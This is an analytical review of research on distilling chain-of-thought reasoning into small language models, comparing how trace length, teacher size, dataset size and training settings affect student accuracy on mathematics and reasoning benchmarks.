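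The gap was −7.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, +1.7 for the 7B version and +13.7 for the 32B version. It also changed sign for the Llama students, between 3B (−0.6) and 8B. Li and colleagues conclude that models of 3B or less do not consistently benefit from long traces.

The 32B figure overstates the benefit of long traces because the short traces were generated by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model as the 32B student. The student trained on short traces was therefore learning to imitate itself and had little to gain. The figures for the small students don't have this problem.

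Li and colleagues also measured a teacher-size gap, which is a student's accuracy after training on traces from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct minus its accuracy after training on traces from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The pattern was similar, in that small students did not reliably benefit from the 72B teacher and tended to learn better from the 3B one, while larger students learned better from the 72B teacher. This is unsurprising for students of 7B or more, because the 3B teacher is weaker than they are.

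### The missing untuned scores

Li and colleagues compared the two copies only with each other and gave no scores for the untuned students, even in the appendix. Their comparison therefore can't rule out that a student trained on short traces does better than one trained on long traces but worse than an untuned one.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran the experiments with the published data and code on Qwen2.5 students from 0.5B to 32B. It gave every model the same test prompt and used each student's score before training as the baseline. In most configurations, the student scored lower after training than before. The gap was therefore mostly a difference between two drops in score.

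Qwen2.5's instruct models already solve many of these problems, and Kajitsuka and colleagues list several ways in which training on good solutions could still make them worse at mathematics. The student may forget what it knew, the teacher's style may conflict with its own, or the traces may be worse than the data its developer used. They also found that runs with fewer parameter updates lost less on MATH-500, which fits the simple explanation that training moved the students too far from their starting point.

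Other groups found losses against the same baseline. In the worst cases Luo and colleagues report, students with 3B parameters or fewer lost 75% of their original accuracy, in relative terms, after training on 8,000 long traces. Larger students may avoid such losses. *MiCoTA* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became more accurate than its untuned version after training on a strong teacher's long traces.

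At the smallest model sizes, even short traces seem to risk lowering scores. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained 0.5B and 1B students from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They used three pairs of teachers, each a reasoning model and a short-answer model, and blended the two in six proportions to get traces of graded length. Across nine combinations of student and teacher pair, each tested at six trace lengths, the trained student scored below the untrained one on MATH-500 in 41 of 54 results. With the shortest traces, this happened in six of the nine combinations.

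### What the shared questions leave out

Li and colleagues kept only the questions that both teachers in a comparison answered correctly. The comparison is fair because the two copies see identical questions, but it excludes the hard problems that only the stronger teacher can solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that a developer would never discard those problems, because solving more of the questions is one of the main reasons to pay for a strong teacher.

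A second experiment, on BIG-Bench Hard, did not use the filter. It covered 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untuned students by more than 30 points on average, and it used only students smaller than their teachers. Training now helped in most cases. Evidence of a size effect would be tasks where the weaker teacher, or the one with shorter traces, produced the better student at the smallest sizes, with that advantage shrinking or reversing for larger students.

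| Comparison | Tasks where training helped | Tasks with the size effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short traces (Qwen2.5-32B) and long traces (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 10 | 2 |
| Small teacher (14B) and large teacher (72B) | 11 | 8 |

The effect nearly disappeared for trace length. For teacher size, it appeared in most tasks, more often than the abstract's phrase "does not consistently dominate" suggests. But each task has only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single run. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four representative tasks with three random seeds, no size effect was consistent across the seeds.

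The practical advice is to check first that training beats the untuned model, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the candidates differ a lot. When Kajitsuka and colleagues put the filter back, they found that a stronger teacher helped mainly by providing more correct examples, and much less by providing better reasoning in each one.

### A repeat at 1.5B, 3B and 7B

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of trace lengths with Qwen2.5 students in *MI-Distillation*. On MATH-500, short traces gave better results at 1.5B and 3B, and long traces were slightly better at 7B, so the advantage switched from short to long traces in the same size range as before. They sampled replies and averaged several runs per test, so greedy decoding can't fully explain why small students did badly with long traces.

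They give full results for two 3B students:

| Test | Long-trace gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Long-trace gap, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| MATH-500 | −8.2 | −6.2 |
| AMC 2023 | −8.0 | −4.4 |
| AIME 2024 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | −5.9 | −3.6 |
| Minerva (university-level quantitative problems) | −5.2 | −3.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, multiple choice) | −6.6 | −1.5 |
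| Average | −5.5 | −3.0 |

The only positive figure is on GSM8K, the easiest of the tests. The AIME gaps mean little, because both students score about 5% or less.

The long-trace teacher scored higher on MATH-500 than the short-trace teacher, 90% against 85%, but its students did worse. Its MATH-500 solutions averaged about 3,100 tokens, and about 5,200 on the hardest level, while the short-trace teacher's averaged about 500. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options earns 25%, the Qwen student scored 25.9% after training on short traces and 19.3% after long ones. A score that far below guessing suggests that some replies never reached a valid answer, though with about 200 questions this isn't certain. Like Li and colleagues' results, these don't include scores for the untuned students.

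### What the gradients look like

Lan and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients that training follows. A gradient gives the direction and strength of the change to the model that would lower the loss fastest. They computed gradients on short and long solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500, for the query, key, value and output matrices in the model's attention layers.

The gradient of a matrix is itself a matrix, and one can split it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Two numbers summarise the result:

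- The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths, so it measures the total push on the matrix.
- The effective rank measures how many directions share that push. If p is each direction's share of the total, it equals exp(−Σ p log p).

If a gradient has four directions with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1, its nuclear norm and effective rank are both 4. If the strengths are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the nuclear norm is still 4, but the effective rank drops to about 1.4 because nearly all of the strength is in one direction.

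The table shows how the two measures changed when Lan and colleagues replaced short traces with long ones. Each range covers the four kinds of matrix.

| Student | Change in nuclear norm | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5% to +23% | −2.0 to +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +23% to +44% | −6.1 to −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +58% to +80% | −5.6 to −2.0 |

Long traces produce larger gradients than short ones in every student, and the gap grows with model size. Lan and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each reply, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. In students of 3B parameters and up, the gradients from long traces are also concentrated in fewer directions. Lan and colleagues conclude that only the larger students can turn a long trace into a strong, coherent change.

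The results only partly support that explanation. The effective rank falls about as much at 3B as at 7B, but long traces lowered the 3B student's MATH-500 score by 8 points and slightly raised the 7B student's. Concentration therefore can't explain why long traces hurt one model and helped the other. The nuclear norm rises steadily across the three sizes, but so would almost any quantity that depends on size. A large gradient can also mean that the text is far from what the student would write itself, which is a reason to expect worse results. A gradient describes a single update, so it can't show whether thousands of updates leave the model better or worse.

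### Knowledge, starting point and style

Li and colleagues offer three other observations about why small students struggle.

A small student that already specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general one, so part of the difficulty may be that a weak student doesn't know the subject well enough to follow the steps. If a trace uses a theorem the student has never properly learned, the student can copy the sentence without being able to use the idea elsewhere. This fits the matched comparisons, where steps helped only students that could already carry out each one.

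The gap between short and long traces was larger for small base models than for instruct models. A base model still has to learn how to respond to requests, and long traces make that slower and harder to learn.

Li and colleagues compared the tokens that a student model preferred before and after training, and found that training on long traces mainly changed its preference for stylistic words such as "wait". A small student may therefore learn the style of careful reasoning before it learns to reason carefully. In the long trace for the cookie problem, "Wait" leads to a useful check, but a model could learn to write the word without checking anything.

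Kim, Jung and colleagues could test a version of this idea because they trained with LoRA, which stores all the changes in a small add-on. In students trained on long traces, they found a shared set of directions, between 5 and 8 of the 16 available, that carried the long-winded style. Removing those directions cut words like "wait" and "recheck" to 10% or less of their former frequency and left short, complete solutions. The style can apparently be removed, but none of the edited students beat the untuned model's average on MATH-500.

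They also found that much of the harm from long traces comes from replies that never finish. As the training traces became shorter, accuracy rose mostly because more replies reached an answer before the length limit. Among finished replies, accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations as traces became shorter. This comparison favours students trained on long traces, because they finish fewer problems and the ones they finish are easier. Still, a small student trained on long traces may often fail because it reaches the length limit, rather than because it makes a wrong step.

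### Full traces against compressed ones

A larger experiment from June 2026 points the other way. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote every trace to between 9% and 21% of its original length on average. Griot and colleagues trained four students, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on the full traces and on each compressed version.

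These are the overall accuracies after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The compressed column shows the better of the two compressed versions.

| Student | Qwen teacher, full | Compressed | Gap | gpt-oss teacher, full | Compressed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 50.0% | +3.2 | 57.7% | 51.9% | +5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | +5.0 | 75.4% | 67.1% | +8.3 |
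| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | +3.2 | 86.6% | 83.0% | +3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | +4.6 | 84.4% | 77.6% | +6.8 |

Full traces also outperformed shorter ones in all six comparisons with LoRA. Griot and colleagues report that the gap was narrowest for the 0.8B student, and suggest that such a small model benefits less from the teacher's full exploration. But the 0.8B student had the narrowest gap only with the Qwen teacher, at 2.2 points. With the gpt-oss teacher, its gap was 5.9 points, wider than the 9B student's 3.7.

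On the mathematics questions, which are closest to the earlier experiments, the 0.8B student scored 8 to 17 points higher with full traces. Li and colleagues found the opposite for both smaller and larger students.

Griot and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B compare each compressed trace from the Qwen teacher with its original. It rated 98% of them faithful, so poor compression is not an obvious explanation. But it judged that only about 86% of the compressed GSM8K traces supported the correct answer by themselves. The rewriting may have lost something on these problems, which need written arithmetic.

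Compression cut the training text to between 12% and 30% of the original and shortened the students' replies by a factor of 3 to 19. A developer who needs fast replies might well accept a three-point loss at 9B.

### Students that don't stop writing

A model must learn when to end its reply by producing a special end marker, and the 0.8B student sometimes failed to learn this. After full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's traces, which Llama had compressed, it hit the 8,192-token cap on 23.1% of the test questions, although half of its replies contained fewer than 1,100 characters of reasoning. When trained with LoRA on the same data, it almost never hit the cap.

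The full-trace copy scored 5.1 points higher than the compressed-trace copy, which left some replies unfinished. If those replies were all marked wrong, the compressed-trace copy would have caught up by getting 22% of them right. With LoRA, nearly every reply finished and full traces still led by 2.2 points, so the stopping problem explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

Answer-only training caused the worst failures. After full fine-tuning without traces, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B kept generating until they hit the length cap on 99.9% of questions, and the 0.8B model's accuracy was 0.1%. Griot and colleagues suspect that base models need a different training setup to learn to answer without reasoning. These answer-only scores are therefore weak evidence about the value of reasoning steps.

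Full traces can cause the problem too, and they affected the 8B model most. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA on the Qwen teacher's full traces, hit the cap on 15.4% of questions. It was also the only student that did better on mathematics with compressed traces, scoring 58.1% against 45.8% with full traces. With the gpt-oss teacher, whose full traces are about half as long, it hit the cap on only 4.4% of questions and did better on mathematics with full traces, scoring 69.0% against 63.2%.

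For the same student and questions, changing the teacher moved the gap from −12.3 to +5.8. The students most prone to running on also gained the most from the less wordy teacher. Training on its full traces instead of the Qwen teacher's raised overall accuracy by 4 to 5 points for the 0.8B and Llama students, but by almost nothing for the 9B student. The two teachers differ in more than trace length, but this is what one would expect if long traces hurt mainly when the student can't finish them.

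Griot and colleagues also tried cutting each of the Qwen teacher's traces to the length of its compressed version and keeping the final answer. This worked badly for the weaker students, because a trace that breaks off and jumps to the answer teaches the student to do the same. Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA on these cut traces scored 41.7% overall, below the 59.0% it reached after training on answers alone.

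### An 8B and an 11B model on the same Polish data

In the Polish experiment, the same long traces harmed an 8B model and helped an 11B one. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026, *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*) translated 22,571 examples from mathematics, programming and science into Polish, with traces of about 2,600 tokens. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the traces in several ways, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. Traces are about 400 tokens long in one version and about 9,900 in another.

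The students were PLLuM-8B, based on Llama 3.1, and Bielik-11B, based on Mistral 7B. Their developers had trained both further on Polish text. The table shows accuracy on held-out Polish questions of the same kind, accuracy on a hard English reasoning test, and average accuracy over six tests that also include reading comprehension and general requests.

| Student and data | Polish reasoning | Hard English reasoning | Average of six tests |
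|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B, untuned | 31.6% | 17.2% | 49.4% |
| Summarised (400 tokens) | 35.2% | 7.0% | 46.3% |
| Detailed (2,600 tokens) | 37.4% | 9.4% | 51.3% |
| Lengthy (9,900 tokens) | 30.9% | 7.0% | 34.9% |
| Bielik-11B, untuned | 62.4% | 52.1% | 78.1% |
| Summarised | 52.9% | 26.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed | 67.1% | 53.7% | 79.2% |
| Lengthy | 70.1% | 59.9% | 77.1% |

Whether the 8B model does better with long traces than with summarised ones depends on which traces count as long. On Polish reasoning, it scores 4.3 points lower with the lengthy traces than with the summarised version, but 2.2 points higher with the detailed ones. The detailed traces are close in length to the long traces of the earlier experiments, so this small gain agrees with what Li and colleagues found. The 11B model scores 17.2 and 14.2 points higher with the lengthy and detailed traces, respectively.

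Length by itself didn't help either student model. Langner and colleagues made a fourth version of the traces in childlike language, with about 3,700 tokens per trace, that replaced the calculations with vague phrases. Both students scored lower on average with this version than with the 400-token summaries.

They say a smaller model needs concise data, while a larger one can use "thinking space". In mathematics, the 8B model improved only with the summarised traces, from 10.3% to 13.0%, a reported relative gain of 26.2%. If mathematics made up the same share of the 900 test questions as of the training data, the gain is about seven questions.

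Besides differing by 3 billion parameters, the two models come from different families, and Bielik scored nearly twice as high as PLLuM on Polish reasoning before this training. Langner and colleagues trained PLLuM for two passes over the data and Bielik for three, and PLLuM's peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was almost six times as high. A high learning rate on very long text could plausibly damage a model, and training on the long version of the data did lower PLLuM's scores on ordinary requests by almost half.

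The training limit was 8,192 tokens, but the average example in the lengthy data, including its question and answer, had more than 10,600. If the software cut off the excess, as training software commonly does, many examples ended before the final answer. Bielik did well despite any truncation, so truncation doesn't always ruin training, but the possibility makes it hard to attribute PLLuM's collapse to long reasoning itself.

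Langner and colleagues also tried to predict which data would work best from properties of the text, such as how repetitive it is. For Bielik, ranking the four datasets by repetitiveness gave the same order as ranking them by score on the hard English test. This match may be chance. Two unrelated rankings of four datasets agree perfectly one time in 24, and Langner and colleagues report more than 150 such correlations. Three of the four datasets were also almost equally repetitive.

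### Why the experiments disagree

From 8B upwards the experiments mostly agree that full or long traces beat short ones, apart from very long traces and the Llama student that kept hitting the cap. The conflict is about students of 3B or less. Griot and colleagues tested just one of those, at 0.8B, and their design differs from that of Li and colleagues in several ways at once:

| | Long and short traces (2025) | Full and compressed traces (2026) |
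|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 7,500 questions at most | about 283,000 |
| Subject | competition mathematics | 63% medicine, 34% mathematics (Qwen teacher) |
| Source of the short traces | a second model's own solutions | rewritten long traces |
| Typical reply after short-trace training | 576 tokens (3B student) | 150 to 320 tokens |
| Qwen students | mainly instruct models | base models |
| Mathematics tests | from grade school to olympiad | mostly GSM8K |

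The short traces differ between the two designs. Training on the compressed traces produced replies at most about half as long as those in the earlier work, so some of the traces may have been too short. A 576-token solution can contain every step, while a 200-token rewrite of a long trace may have merged steps that a small student needs to see separately. In that case, the best length for a 0.8B student could lie between the two, which neither group tested.

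The choice of test probably contributes too. Three quarters of the mathematics questions that Griot and colleagues used come from GSM8K, the test on which Lan and colleagues' 3B Llama student gained from long traces. Easy problems leave a student room to finish a long trace. But the 3B Qwen student lost 2.7 points on GSM8K, so an easy test doesn't guarantee a gain.

The effect of trace length may depend on whether the student starts as an instruct model or a base model. Qwen2.5's instruct models were already good at short solutions, and the short traces came from another model in the same family, so training on them required very little change. A base model has no established habit of writing short solutions to lose. This would explain why full traces did well with Qwen3.5-0.8B, but Li and colleagues found that short traces had a larger advantage when their small students were base models.

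The remaining difference between the two designs, and the largest, is the amount of data. The 0.8B student was trained on about 38 times as many examples as Li and colleagues' student models, and its full traces from the Qwen teacher totaled 635 million tokens. A small model might need that much training to learn to complete a long trace, but neither group tested the effect of changing only the number of examples.

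## How many long traces a small model needs

In June 2025 Luo and colleagues varied the number of long traces used to train nine instruct models, keeping the teacher, the source of the questions and the tests the same. The models were Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, Llama at 1B, 3B and 8B, and Gemma 3 at 1B. The training questions came from a public collection of about 225,000 maths problems, each with one correct trace from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained each model on six amounts of this data, from 8,000 to 220,000 traces, and compared its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 with its score before training.

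### A dip, then a recovery

After training on 8,000 traces, accuracy fell in models of every size. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B dropped from 24% to about 6%. Scores rose again with more data, sooner in larger models. The 14B model was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5B model was slightly above its own after 32,000. Two of the smallest models were still below their starting scores after all 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

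Reply length moved in the opposite direction. In every model, it rose sharply after 8,000 traces and then fell as the data grew. At 32,000 traces, the 14B model scored 66% with replies of about 4,000 tokens, while the 7B model scored 53% with replies of about 5,000.

This curve may explain much of the disagreement over trace length. Li and colleagues trained on at most 7,500 questions, which puts their student models at the bottom of the dip. Griot and colleagues used about 283,000, more than the largest amount on the curve. Takanami and Pehlevan also derived a similar worsening and recovery for a much simpler student model.

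### From "double-check" to wrong answers

Luo and colleagues attribute the dip to the student first learning the style of the traces, such as announcing a recheck or trying a second method. This makes its replies longer, and errors build up because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

To check the first link, they counted the MATH-500 replies that re-examined their own reasoning, by searching for phrases like "double-check" and "think again" and by having GPT-4o-mini judge each reply. The share of such replies from the Qwen models rose from fewer than 5% before training to about 75% after 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B models, the reflective replies were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others at every amount of training data. This is a correlation, and hard problems could well lead to both reflection and longer replies.

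For the second link, they built an arithmetic test, which needs no subject knowledge and leaves little choice of method. Each of its 400 problems is a random expression with 5 to 15 operations on numbers from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result is a whole number. Most models did much worse after training on 8,000 traces, then gradually recovered. Qwen2.5-7B's replies grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 while its accuracy dropped by 30% (the paper doesn't specify whether in points or relative terms). The 1B and 3B Llama models were exceptions, but they had scored below 20% to begin with.

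One of the problems is (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. The untuned Qwen2.5-3B solves it in a few lines, including the step 11,250 + 59 = 11,309. After training on 8,000 traces, the same model splits 59 into 50 and 9 and writes that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290. It rechecks the sum three times and repeats the error each time. It also tries adding the numbers in another order, which gives 11,340, and after more than 5,000 tokens it settles on 11,430. The version trained on 64,000 traces also rechecks everything several times, but its checks and answer are correct.

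I read this example a little differently from Luo and colleagues. The answer needs ten operations both before and after training, but the model became worse at a simple addition, and its checks didn't catch the error because they repeated it. Training may have made the individual steps less reliable as well as adding more of them.

The compounding-error account also requires the extra steps to affect the answer, and many don't. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off correct replies from several reasoning models after each step and forced an answer. For the 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, they could remove an average of the last 61% of the steps on MATH-500 and still get a correct answer. Steps after that point can hurt only if they lead the model to change a right answer or leave it no room to give one. The study tested only correct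 replies, so it can't show what goes wrong in the failures.

### What else grew with the data

Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed at 5 × 10⁻⁵, but they raised the batch size along with the data. The batch size is the number of examples that the training software averages over before each update to the weights. Their settings imply these numbers of updates:

| Traces | Passes over the data | Batch size | Updates |
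|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | 8 | 4,000 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 16 | 4,000 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 64,000 | 3 | 64 | 3,000 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 128 | 3,000 |
| 220,000 | 2 | 128 | about 3,400 |

Every student therefore took roughly the same number of steps, which is a sensible control in one respect. But each step averaged over 8 examples at 8,000 traces and 128 examples at 128,000. Averaging over 16 times as many examples cuts the noise in an update's direction to about a quarter. A small batch with an unchanged learning rate could by itself disrupt a small model's training. Training on 8,000 traces with a batch size of 128, or on 220,000 with a batch size of 8, would separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of traces, but Luo and colleagues ran neither experiment.

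A recipe with larger batches gave a milder result. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds public reasoning datasets, tuned its training settings separately for each dataset size. It chose five passes, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128 for datasets of about 3,000 to 32,000 traces. The passes and learning rate are close to those of Luo and colleagues, but on 8,000 traces this recipe makes only about 310 updates, compared with their 4,000.

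In one pair of closely matched experiments, both groups trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 32,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for NuminaMath questions and averaged its scores on the same three maths tests. Guha and colleagues' model scored 58.5%, compared with 46.3% for the untuned model, and Luo and colleagues' model scored 53%. Guha and colleagues also allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens, twice Luo and colleagues' limit, so batch size doesn't explain the whole 5.5-point gap.

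Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 instruct models on 50,000 traces, in one pass with LoRA, at batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. Average accuracy over five tests stayed between 24.0% and 24.3% for the 3B model and between 39.4% and 39.8% for the 7B model. This is somewhat reassuring about the upper part of Luo and colleagues' range, but the study didn't test a batch size of 8, where Luo and colleagues found the most damage.

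The learning rate mattered more. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, some of the 7B runs collapsed, and the average MATH-500 score fell to 63.5%, from about 78% at the two lower rates. The 3B model was not very sensitive to the learning rate, but it lost accuracy at every rate, averaging about 57% on MATH-500 after training, down from 66%. So a dip at 3B also appears with a different training method, a different teacher and larger batches, and batch size is unlikely to explain all of it.

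### Fewer traces, more passes

The clearest test of whether a student needs many different traces is to hold the number of updates and the batch size fixed. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this with three base models. Each run used a batch size of one and made 51,200 updates, either by reading 51,200 traces once or by reading fewer traces many times. The table shows average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

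| Passes | Different traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that a model trained for 16 passes over 3,200 traces scored more than twice as high as one trained for a single pass over 51,200. They had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison if anything favours the large dataset.

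The scores stopped rising at about the point where the model had memorised its training text. After 16 passes, Olmo3-7B's top prediction for the next token matched the training trace 98% of the time. Qwen3-4B reached 96% after eight passes, when its score peaked, and further repetition cut that score by more than half. Smaller models seem to benefit less from repetition before it starts to do harm. The experiment included no model below 4B, so the best number of passes for a 1B model is unknown.

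The number of distinct traces still matters. With an 8B teacher and the number of passes fixed at 16, increasing the traces from 400 to 1,600 raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5%, although the larger run also made four times as many updates.

Much of the benefit of repetition came from learning to stop. These are Olmo3-7B's results on GPQA, with replies of up to 30,000 tokens:

| Passes | Different traces | Replies that finished | Correct, of all replies | Correct, of finished replies |
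|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished replies barely changed. The replies that finish after one pass are probably to easier questions, so the model may have improved more than the last column suggests. Even so, when a lightly trained student fails, it is mostly because it never gives an answer.

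That may also explain the dip at 8,000 traces. Luo and colleagues made four passes over that subset, and a reply that reached their cap of 16,384 tokens would have counted as wrong even if its steps were sound. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses the share of cut-off replies to judge whether a model has trained for long enough, because a model with too little long-trace training keeps repeating the same ideas.

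Kajitsuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that runs with fewer updates lost less. Both findings can be right if a moderate number of updates does the most harm. A few updates would barely change an instruct model, a moderate number would disrupt its old habits before the new ones worked, and a large number would let it finish learning the new ones. Kopiczko and colleagues started from base models, which had no such habits to disrupt.

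### From fifty thousand traces to a million

Bondarenko and colleagues followed the same two instruct models up to much larger datasets. Their 350,000 traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and their 1.2 million, the latest OpenThoughts set, from QwQ-32B. The table shows the average of AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, the three tests that Luo and colleagues used:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
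| None | 37.0% | 48.7% |
| 50,000 traces, one pass, LoRA | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| 350,000 traces, five passes, all weights | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| 1.2 million traces, five passes, LoRA | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| 1.2 million traces, five passes, all weights | 75.3% | 81.7% |

The 50,000-trace row averages over several settings at a batch size of 64, excluding the unstable learning rate for the 7B model. With that many traces, the 3B model scored seven points lower than before training, and the 7B model's score was unchanged. With 1.2 million traces, the 3B model doubled its starting score and scored far higher than the untuned 7B model, so a 3B model can benefit from long traces.

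The number of traces explains only part of the gain. The set of 350,000 includes about 94,000 traces on mathematics and the set of 1.2 million includes 850,000, so the larger set is much closer to the tests. The training method also matters, especially for the smaller model. LoRA lost 4.7 points at 7B but 24.6 at 3B, perhaps because the smaller model needed more changes than LoRA's added weights could hold.

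The best-known small models of this kind came from DeepSeek. As the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. These are the scores of its students up to 14B, next to models trained on the 1.2 million OpenThoughts traces:

| Student | Examples | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
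|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 1.5B | 800,000 | – / 28.9% | – / 83.9% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 7B | 800,000 | – / 55.5% | – / 92.8% |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 8B | 800,000 | – / 50.4% | – / 89.1% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 14B | 800,000 | – / 69.7% | – / 93.9% |
| Bondarenko and colleagues' Qwen, 3B | 1.2 million | 9% / 51% | 66% / 92% |
| Bondarenko and colleagues' Qwen, 7B | 1.2 million | 10% / 61% | 76% / 95% |
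| OpenThinker3-7B (Guha and colleagues) | 1.2 million | 15.0% / 69.0% | 70.8% / 90.0% |

DeepSeek writes that its students beat the original instruction-tuned versions, but its score table compares them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two large models from 2024. The 1.5B student beat both on the maths tests and on contest programming problems from Codeforces, where it was rated 954 to GPT-4o's 759 and Claude's 717. But it scored 33.8% on GPQA to GPT-4o's 49.9%, and 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, to GPT-4o's 32.9%. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, the 1.5B and 7B students started from Qwen2.5's maths models, which gave them a head start over general ones.

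The last two rows of the table have the same starting model and dataset, but their reported AIME 2024 scores differ by five points before training and eight points after it, so such comparisons are only rough.

OpenThoughts also released a series of 7B models, which gives a rough picture of growth with data:

| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 15.0% | 8.0% |
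| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

Training on 17,000 traces brought no gain on AIME 2024. The main improvement came between 100,000 and a million traces. The last step added only a fifth more data but raised scores by 8 and 15 points, so better questions and a better teacher must account for most of that gain.

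A million traces can also come from far fewer than a million questions. Guha and colleagues had the teacher answer each question up to 16 times, so their 1.2 million traces may cover as few as 75,000 different questions, about a third of the number in Luo and colleagues' largest subset. In earlier experiments with 31,600 traces, using several answers to each of fewer questions worked about as well as using one answer to each of more questions. This agrees with the repetition result, except that here the student sees new solutions instead of the same ones again.

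### Reinforcement learning after the traces

Developers often follow trace training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage requires only a way to check the final answer, not a teacher. Luo and colleagues applied it to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, using about 8,000 problems from MATH, eight attempts at each, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They started from three versions of each model, which were the original, one trained on 8,000 traces, and one trained on 128,000.

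Reinforcement learning improved the untouched models only slightly. The models trained on 8,000 traces stayed behind the untouched ones throughout and gave longer replies, so reinforcement learning didn't repair the damage. Those trained on 128,000 traces improved faster and finished much higher. Developers commonly use fewer than 10,000 traces as a warm-up before reinforcement learning, which may do more harm than good for models this small.

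Training on 128,000 traces had left the 0.5B model below its starting score. Luo and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning it was 13% above its original level and more than 60% above its level just before. These figures are consistent only as relative changes. From a starting score of 14%, they imply a drop to about 10% and then a rise to about 16%, a net gain of around two percentage points.

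DeepSeek also struggled with reinforcement learning in small models that had not first been trained on traces. Its early attempts with a 7B and a 16B model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models repeated themselves as their replies grew longer. A later run of about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version. The newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 55.5% after training on R1's traces.

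Other groups then applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's trace-trained models. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the 1.5B model with two such successors:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | AIME 2024, at least one right answer in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 29.3% | 24.3% | 82.9% | 79.8% |
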